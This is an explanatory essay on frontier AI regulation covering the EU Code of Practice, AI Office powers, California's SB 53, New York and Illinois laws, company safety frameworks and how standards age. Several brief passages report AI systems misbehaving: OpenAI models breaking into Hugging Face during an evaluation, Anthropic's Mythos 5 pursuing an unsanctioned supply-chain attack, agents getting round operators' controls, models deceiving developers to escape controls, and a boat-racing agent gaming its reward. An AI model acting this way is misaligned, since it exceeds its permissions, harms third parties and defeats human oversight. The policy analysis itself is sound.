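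Much of the Code depends on the word "appropriate". The glossary lets a provider meet this requirement through best practice, the state of the art, or something newer still. Best practice means what providers themselves accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. The state of the art goes beyond that, to the forefront of research. Many measures require at least the state of the art. Where they require only what is appropriate, the definition makes industry practice part of the standard, which can then change along with that practice.

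### What signing gives a developer

A developer can show that it meets the Act by signing the Code or in some other way. The Commission and the AI Board confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was adequate for this purpose. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

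Signatories to the Code do not get immunity. The Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but that is the effect of a harmonised standard. The Code serves as a substitute until European standards, which are running late, take effect.

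Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) covered the first list of signatories. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Outlook Business (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. Meta refused to sign, and according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

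The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many companies it covers. The nine experts wrote it assuming that it would cover about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. If the Commission does neither, much smaller firms will have to meet duties that the experts designed for a few rich laboratories.

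Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to promote consistent application of the Code. The taskforce, which includes developers, will work out much of what words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" mean in practice.

### The AI Office's powers

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matches to their articles in the Act:

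- It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model itself and obtain access for that purpose (Article 92).
- It can order a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk, or to take a model off the market (Article 93).
- It can impose fines (Article 101), which Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

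All four apply whether or not a developer has signed. The AI Office would normally begin with a request for information and go on to an evaluation if the answers were insufficient. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool, a tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for firms that build products on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement.

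*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has only 36 people. Nine experts had backed a call for 100 people in the AI Safety unit, and thought the Commission would have to recruit faster and pay technical staff better to get them.

### How much of the text came from industry

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and co-authors (2025) looked for overlap between the Code's third draft, which had 16 safety commitments, and industry practice. For each measure, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, and copied out any passage that seemed relevant. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for more than half of the measures. They presented these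 as evidence of precedent, not as a judgement on whether any company complied with the law.

Most of the draft's topics were therefore familiar to several developers. But a relevant passage in a company's policy may promise much less than the measure it matches. For example, a researcher could fairly match a company's statement that it "works with outside experts where helpful" to a measure requiring independent evaluation, although the wording leaves the company free to skip that evaluation. A written policy also doesn't prove that staff follow it. The method can also understate a company's precautions, because the company may not publish all of them.

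A match between the Code and a company's policy also doesn't show which influenced the other. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). More than half of those frameworks dated from 2025, when the first two drafts of the Code were already public, so some companies may have written their policies with the Code in mind. Companies and the Code's drafters could also have drawn on the same sources, such as the Seoul commitments.

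The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes what company frameworks had in common. In an AI Frontiers article published two days after the final Code, Henry Papadatos argues that several of the Code's requirements went further. He had given feedback on the drafts and thinks well of the result, so his judgement is informed but not neutral.

| Requirement in the final Code | Company practice at about that time | Relation to practice |
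|---|---|---|
| A written framework with risk tiers | Common among leading developers, but with differing tiers and thresholds | Follows practice, and adds a duty to justify the tiers |
| Tests for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities | The main focus of most frameworks | Follows practice |
| Assessment of all four compulsory risks | No company covered all four comprehensively, according to AI Frontiers | Goes beyond it |
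| Modelling the steps that lead to harm | Many frameworks mentioned it; AI Frontiers thought companies often neglected it | Makes an uneven practice compulsory |
| Estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm | Companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds | Goes beyond it |
| Independent outside evaluation | Voluntary | Goes beyond it, with exceptions |
| Public summaries of frameworks and model reports | Some companies published neither | Makes an uneven practice general, where necessary for safety |

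The Code's general design is codified practice, since it follows the same steps as the companies' own safety frameworks. One of its additions is an estimate of harm, which addresses a weakness that Ziosi and colleagues found in those frameworks. A company's estimate may still be poor, though, and the Code allows a verbal score such as "moderate".

In one place the drafters accepted past practice with very little proof. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model released before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model need not have gone through the assessment that the Code requires of new ones. When a catastrophe is rare, a few years on the market without one are weak evidence of safety,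 as the arithmetic in the previous section showed.

The Code now influences the companies in turn. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of company policies and on SB 53. A developer that adapts it will make a European requirement part of its own practice, which a later drafter could then codify.

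### Whose knowledge was missing

The consultation was good at collecting explicit knowledge that people were willing to share. Developers could explain which proposals were unworkable, and academics could point out weak test methods. Three rounds of comments also let participants correct the drafters, a check that an official working alone would not have had.

But the experts had no access to what developers chose to withhold. They finished writing more than a year before the AI Office could demand documents, so developers didn't have to hand over failed tests, near misses or details of attempted thefts. The experts indirectly acknowledged this gap in their statement, predicting that compliance will give the AI Office "unique information" about how developers manage risk. A second edition could use much better evidence than the first, and the experts suggested regular reviews, for instance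 every two years.

An online process with about 1,000 participants was also poorly suited to sharing secret information. Representatives of member states took part, but an intelligence analyst could hardly have told such a meeting which groups were seeking a weapon. The developers' workshops were more private, but they favoured knowledge from inside the laboratories. Hospital technicians, DNA suppliers and victims of cyberattacks could have registered like anyone else, but they had no separate channel. In March 2025, during the last round of drafting, the chairs were still planning special workshops for civil society and for firms that build on others' models.

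The Code partly makes up for this missing knowledge by requiring developers to gather information from outside the model when they analyse a risk. It suggests methods such as expert panels and consultations with affected communities. But the developer does this search for its own product, so if it wants a reassuring answer it can choose whom to ask, although the AI Office can now examine its reasons.

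Another gap is that the Code does not cover models that a developer trains and uses solely for its own research, because the Act applies to models on the European market, as AI Frontiers points out. Some of the strongest evidence about loss of control may come from such models. The experts also complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. When two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, objected that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports.

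### Too strict or too weak

Developers and their allies attacked the Code as too strict. AI Frontiers cites a letter in which 46 technology executives asked for a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to Bertuzzi, the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

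Meta's complaint has some basis. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do any of it. The Act also doesn't contain the Code's detailed rules on board committees and random samples of test results. But the Code was meant to fill in the detail, and a developer that dislikes the result may prove its compliance with the Act in another way. How free that choice is depends on whether the AI Office accepts alternatives in practice or treats the Code as the minimum.

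Civil-society groups and some of the parliamentarians who had negotiated the Act thought the experts had conceded too much. Their main complaint was about fundamental rights. The first draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but from the third draft onwards it was only something for developers to consider. The drafters had a legal reason to narrow the list of systemic risks, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and much simpler models can also discriminate. Another reason may have been that few companies had existing practices on discrimination to codify. The 2026 safety report found that only a minority of frameworks dealt with discrimination at scale.

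Other changes and exceptions fit the charge that the Code was weakened. The drafters dropped the performance indicators. A developer may go without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Commission presented the final text as friendly to industry. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

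The last consultations before publication were with developers, so they plausibly obtained some of these concessions. The sequence of events cannot show which ones, because the experts were also under pressure to shorten the text and keep it within the Act. Identifying them would require comparing what each group asked for after the third draft with what the experts changed. The developers did not get everything they wanted, since the final text kept outside evaluation, estimates of harm and unredacted reports to a regulator.

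## How developers' own practice becomes a standard

To turn industry practice into a standard, someone has to find out what developers do, decide which practices should apply to everyone, and give those practices some force. Deciding what to include is hardest because developers' practices differ.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. METR looked for nine elements and found three of them in every framework.

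| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Stated timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
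| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had four. These counts show whether a framework addresses a subject, not how firmly. They are from late 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework and weakened its promise to pause.

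Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put their capability thresholds in different places, as their wording on weapons shows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
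| First serious threshold for weapons | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Point of comparison | None in the threshold's wording | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
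| What follows when a model crosses it | Stronger safeguards that the framework matches to the threshold | Safeguards before release and security controls during development | Mitigations, since the model may otherwise pose a heightened risk |

The higher thresholds differ as well. Anthropic's next level applies to a model that substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme. OpenAI's applies to one that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

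Suppose a new model would help a biology graduate make a known pathogen that she could not have made with the tools of 2021, but a rival company's chatbot would already help her just as much. The new model would still cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI fixed its baseline at 2021. It might not cross Meta's, because Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and the rival's chatbot already offers the same help. If every company made the comparison in Meta's way, each could argue that its model added nothing to what the others' already offered, and the danger could grow without any model crossing a threshold.

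Practice has also changed since METR's comparison. OpenAI tightened its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so a safeguard that applied only at release could not have stopped it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

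The Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading developers founded in 2023, turns companies' practices into shared guidance. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. It covers the field as a whole rather than any one company's methods, so someone drafting a standard would still have to find out how many companies follow a given practice. The association's brief on *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature, so "best practice" means the best that developers currently know how to do, which may not be good enough.

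### Choosing how much practice to codify

A made-up example shows how much the drafter still has to decide. Suppose five developers, A to E, use ten safety measures between them. All five use three of the measures, a majority uses each of another four, and only one or two use each of the last three. A, the most careful, uses nine measures, B uses eight, C seven, D five and E four.

The drafter could write at least three standards from these facts:

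| Rule for including a measure | Measures in the standard | New for A | New for B | New for C | New for D | New for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five developers take it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A majority take it | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| At least one takes it | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A standard with three measures would not change what any developer does today, but it would stop developers from dropping those measures later and would bind a careless newcomer. A standard with seven would require the laggards to improve but require no change from developers A and B. A standard with ten would require even A to add the one measure it lacks. The drafter could truthfully describe any of these standards as based on industry practice.

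Counting also treats every measure as equally useful. If the tenth measure is a cheap check that would catch most thefts of model weights, a drafter who follows the majority leaves out the best of the ten. If it does nothing, a drafter who includes everything makes four more companies spend money on it. To choose well, the drafter has to know what each measure achieves, and a list of who does what doesn't include that. Defenders of codified practice say officials lack this same knowledge.

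If the same rules are applied to METR's twelve frameworks, a standard made only of elements that all twelve share would have no capability thresholds, which are the core of the leading companies' frameworks. A majority standard would have all nine elements, because the least common one appears in seven frameworks. It would fill 19 gaps at six companies but require nothing new of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. To make those three do more, a drafter would have to specify what each element must contain, such as the point of comparison for a weapons threshold, and the three companies' practices conflict on these details.

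### Binding each developer to its own framework

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework, rather than setting one level of strictness for all of them. In the illustration, A would have to keep to its nine measures and E to its four.

The statute does specify ten subjects on which a framework must describe the developer's approach. Most resemble something METR found in existing frameworks, though the matches below are approximate.

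| What the developer must describe | Closest element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| How it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | None | – |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Mitigations based on its assessments | Safeguards on released models | 12 |
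| Review of assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| How it revisits and updates the framework | A procedure for updating | 12 |
| Cybersecurity for unreleased model weights | Security for model weights | 11 |
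| How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | None | – |
| Internal governance to make sure it follows these processes | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get round oversight | None | – |

The legislature codified only some of the developers' practices. It added internal use, which would cover some of the research models that the European Code leaves out. But the law does not require a developer to say when it would halt development, although eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for doing so, or to promise to draw out a model's full capability in tests.

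SB 53 has several other duties:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. As Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains, a large developer must add its risk assessments and the extent to which it used outside evaluators.
- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
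- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the same office. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody need have been hurt.
- A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
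- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel.

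A developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted material for five years. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches.

This design gives developers' lawyers a reason to make specific promises vaguer in the next version. Suppose A promises to run cyber tests every three months, E promises to run them "as appropriate", and both then go six months without a test. A has broken the law, but E may not have, so A carries the greater legal risk even though its promise was more useful.

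### Trust but verify

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened a working group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The report based its principles on "trust but verify". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that SB 53 attempted to put the group's recommendations into law and was much narrower than SB 1047.

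The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), co-written by Marta Ziosi, argues that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need to avoid both risks. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

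This case for codified practice is more modest than the argument from dispersed knowledge. Its supporters can admit that companies' current practices may be poor, because the law's main purpose is to find out how poor they are. But the case holds only if the disclosures are accurate, which depends on how they are checked.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

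The criticism seems largely right. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk give the state information it did not have before, but the developer writes both. An official who doubts a reported test score has no outside audit to compare it with, unless the developer chose to commission one. *Trust but Verify* concedes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

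California has begun to acquire some of the expertise it would need. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The companies recruit from the same small group of people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is at OpenAI.

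### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences minor but meaningful and the convergence more important. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days. It also requires large developers to register with a new frontier AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A permanent office can gain experience comparing different developers' reports, which is harder for a prosecutor who looks at a single company after a complaint.

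Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside evaluation so that someone other than the developer regularly examines the evidence. Of the three laws, it does the most to provide the verification that critics found missing in California. How much verification it provides will depend on how free the evaluators are to choose their tests and report bad results.

The three laws still have the same foundation of published frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares the laws and defends this foundation as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The pace of change is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it is a weaker objection to outside evaluation, which a legislature can require without specifying the tests.

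The state laws have in turn become the model for federal proposals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026 that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states' power to set their own rules. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism" and also proposed strengthening the federal centre that tests AI models.

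A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, appeared in the same week. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that its provisions on frontier models closely track the three state laws. If Congress passed something similar, a practice that began as one company's voluntary policy would have become a national legal requirement in a few years. Each set of drafters would have started from the previous text, so a weakness in the original frameworks could end up in federal law unless someone corrected it along the way.

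### Public promises and the law on deception

A promise can acquire some legal force even if no legislature adopts it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary.

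The companies accepted four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
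4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The third promise improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which did not name anyone to check compliance. But an auditor who asks only whether controls "are operating as intended" takes the developer's intentions as given. A company that intends its filter to block half of all dangerous requests would pass if the filter blocked half.

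The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law. A later statute could therefore draw on the accord, much as SB 53 drew on the companies' frameworks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce the standard because it polices deceptive business practices, which broadly means claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays the argument that a company could face FTC action if it publicly promises these controls and then fails to provide them. Cato welcomes this as a way to combine flexibility with enforcement.

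The argument works best for the most specific promises. It would be easy to bring a case against a company that claimed to have an outside auditor when it had none. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", and the Cato Institute itself asks which agency or document would decide that. The law on deception also gives the FTC little power over a developer that never signed, or one that openly withdraws its promise before breaking it. The law protects people who relied on a company's claims, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have heard of the company.

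Another objection is that the accord sets no limits on the government. The Cato Institute points out that the text lists the companies' duties but does not say what penalties they might face, or whether a good audit would protect them. It worries that an administration could punish a company it disliked, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Courts could also give the accord weight by treating it as industry custom. In a negligence case, a judge or jury might ask whether a developer did what its competitors had all promised to do. American courts have long treated custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most tugs in the trade did not carry them. Judge Learned Hand thought that a whole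 industry could be slow to adopt available precautions. A court that followed him could find a developer negligent even if it did as much as all its rivals.

### Government institutes and best practice

Government specialists can also shape industry practice before anyone makes it binding. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted that November. This helped produce written policies that later drafters could compare.

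The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the subject again in October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, in which it proposed to help develop best practice that formal standards could later draw on. Because AISI tests models, it can find out whether a precaution works as well as how many companies take it. That same month, for example, it assessed the removal of dangerous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download. The filtering was effective and selective but would not necessarily survive further training, a weakness that a survey of company policies would have missed.

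AISI has also published an analysis of a failure of its own, an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

However, the institute sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The article also mentioned reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In September the institute had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If it loses access to the newest models, its advice on best practice will depend more on what the companies choose to tell it.

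Britain and Canada have agreed to work on compatible AI security standards and to identify priorities for common international ones, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). They also plan to share evaluation methods and explore staff exchanges. Staff exchanges could pass on some of the tacit skill that a written standard leaves out.

The US federal standards institute, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency have started instead from established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents and from the federal testing centre's own work with frontier models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes their ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents act without instruction and get round their operators' controls. A consortium task group gave feedback on the practices,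 which include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government.

Such guidance can gain legal effect without a new statute. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it incorporates national standards and industry-consensus best practices, and must then follow that description. If it writes the ten federal practices into its framework, California can enforce them against it.

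## How quickly each kind can be revised

A threshold or test that suits this year's AI models may not suit next year's. Companies can often keep up better than officials, as defenders of codified practice argue, because a company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute. However, an agency with delegated powers can change a rule within days, and companies can use the same freedom to weaken their commitments quickly.

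### Why written requirements age

Drafters often care about something that nobody can measure directly, such as how dangerous a model is, so they write the rule around a measurable stand-in. Speed limits are meant to make driving safe, but police can check a car's speed far more easily than its driver's care. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock use the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule whose stand-in fails to serve its purpose. They borrowed the idea from technical AI safety. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming that it would try to finish the race. The agent scored more by driving in circles to collect power-ups, and it crashed into other boats while doing so.

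A rule that uses a stand-in for harm can be overinclusive, covering harmless conduct, or underinclusive, missing harmful conduct. Any rule that people can follow and enforce will have some error of both kinds, but new technology can make the error grow until the rule is useless.

The American government updated the limit in its supercomputer export controls often enough, but it was slow to recognize that it was measuring the wrong thing. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, so officials raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, ending at more than 400 times the original figure. By the late 1990s, however, buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. The government kept using the same measure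 until 2006.

The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which the Biden administration used in 2023 and California uses in SB 53, has a similar weakness. According to Winter and Bullock, the computation that a given sum can buy has doubled about every two years, and developers have also needed less computation to reach a given level of performance. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost half as much as today, and a firm might use one to train a model with no dangerous ability. The rule would then miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

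*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training computation. Several commentators said it would have made the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 obsolete before the law took effect. Developers can also improve a model's performance without adding to the training total by having it do more computation while it answers a question.

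These examples are strongest as an argument against using a threshold alone to decide whether a model is dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) treats the threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, and recommends a mechanism for updating every threshold. A filter that selects too many models wastes some testing effort, but selecting too few is more dangerous because nobody has to examine the models it misses. The European AI Office can partly remedy this by adding smaller models by name, if it learns of them in time.

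Test scores can become outdated even faster. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The same could happen to a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50 per cent on a fixed test, every new model might exceed that threshold within a year or so, and the scores would no longer show which was the most dangerous.

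Winter and Bullock recommend stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can interpret any proxy the rule uses in light of that purpose, and regularly checking whether the rule still works. They concede that agencies often treat such reviews as box-ticking. They also want agencies to be able to update rules quickly, as the US Commerce Department did with AI chips. The department restricted exports to China in October 2022, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. A year later the department banned exports of the modified chips too, in a rule that took effect less than a week after it was announced.

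### Starting with principles

Regulators can also keep a rule from going out of date by putting less detail in it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. Principles of this kind leave the developer to work out what to do, as performance-based and management-based rules largely do.

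One argument for principles over detailed rules is that safety practices are still young, so a detailed rule could write a poor method into law. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. A principle gives developers a reason to look for better methods, whereas a developer bound by a detailed rule gains little from improving on the measure it requires. Principles also make the regulator's job easier, because an official who couldn't design a good test may still be able to judge whether a developer's test is adequate.

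Schuett and colleagues point out that under principles, a developer cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy the regulator, and the regulator has to judge each case, which takes longer and leaves room for bias. Suppose a developer runs the simulated hospital attack ten times. If a rule requires ten attempts, an inspector only has to count them. But if the law requires "adequate testing", an inspector who thinks ten is too few has to explain why, and may have to defend her view in court against the developer's experts.

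For this reason, the proposal also calls for regulators and independent outsiders to closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and for governments to urgently hire people able to do this oversight. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. A government can adopt principles much faster than it can build that capacity, and if it puts off the oversight, it will have something close to self-regulation. The European evaluation unit reportedly has 36 people, which is few for a system that depends so heavily on judgement.

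Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty because they are few and rich. That will become less true if cheaper computation brings smaller firms over the thresholds. The researchers are also unsure what to conclude from the conflict between developers' incentives and the public interest. It might mean that companies cannot be trusted to interpret principles, or that they would find ways around specific rules.

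Officials can make some requirements specific from the start, such as the kinds of information that developers must report. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from in-house experts and moved towards principles later. Schuett and colleagues say that rules might be preferable for AI if adequate safety measures existed, outsiders could innovate as well as the companies, and legal certainty was a main aim. In 2024 they thought these conditions were not yet met.

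The European Code, which Anderljung helped to draft, follows much of this approach. Because it refers to the "state of the art", a developer's duty can rise without an amendment, but the developer is the first to judge what the state of the art is.

### Europe's late standards for high-risk systems

Europe's harmonised standards missed their August 2025 deadline, which shows a risk of making a law rely on unfinished standards. They support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) explains. These systems include ones that sort job applications. The delay did not postpone the separate duties for frontier models themselves, which the Code of Practice covers.

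Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards in a joint committee. Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, blames the delay partly on the complexity of the work, the bodies' limited resources and a tight timetable. The committee, one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, also has to build consensus among its members. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee could not adopt existing texts for all of them.

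In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the public consultation can skip the final formal vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. The bodies called this exceptional and temporary. They also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. One obvious risk is that the first version of a standard is published with faults that people have already pointed out.

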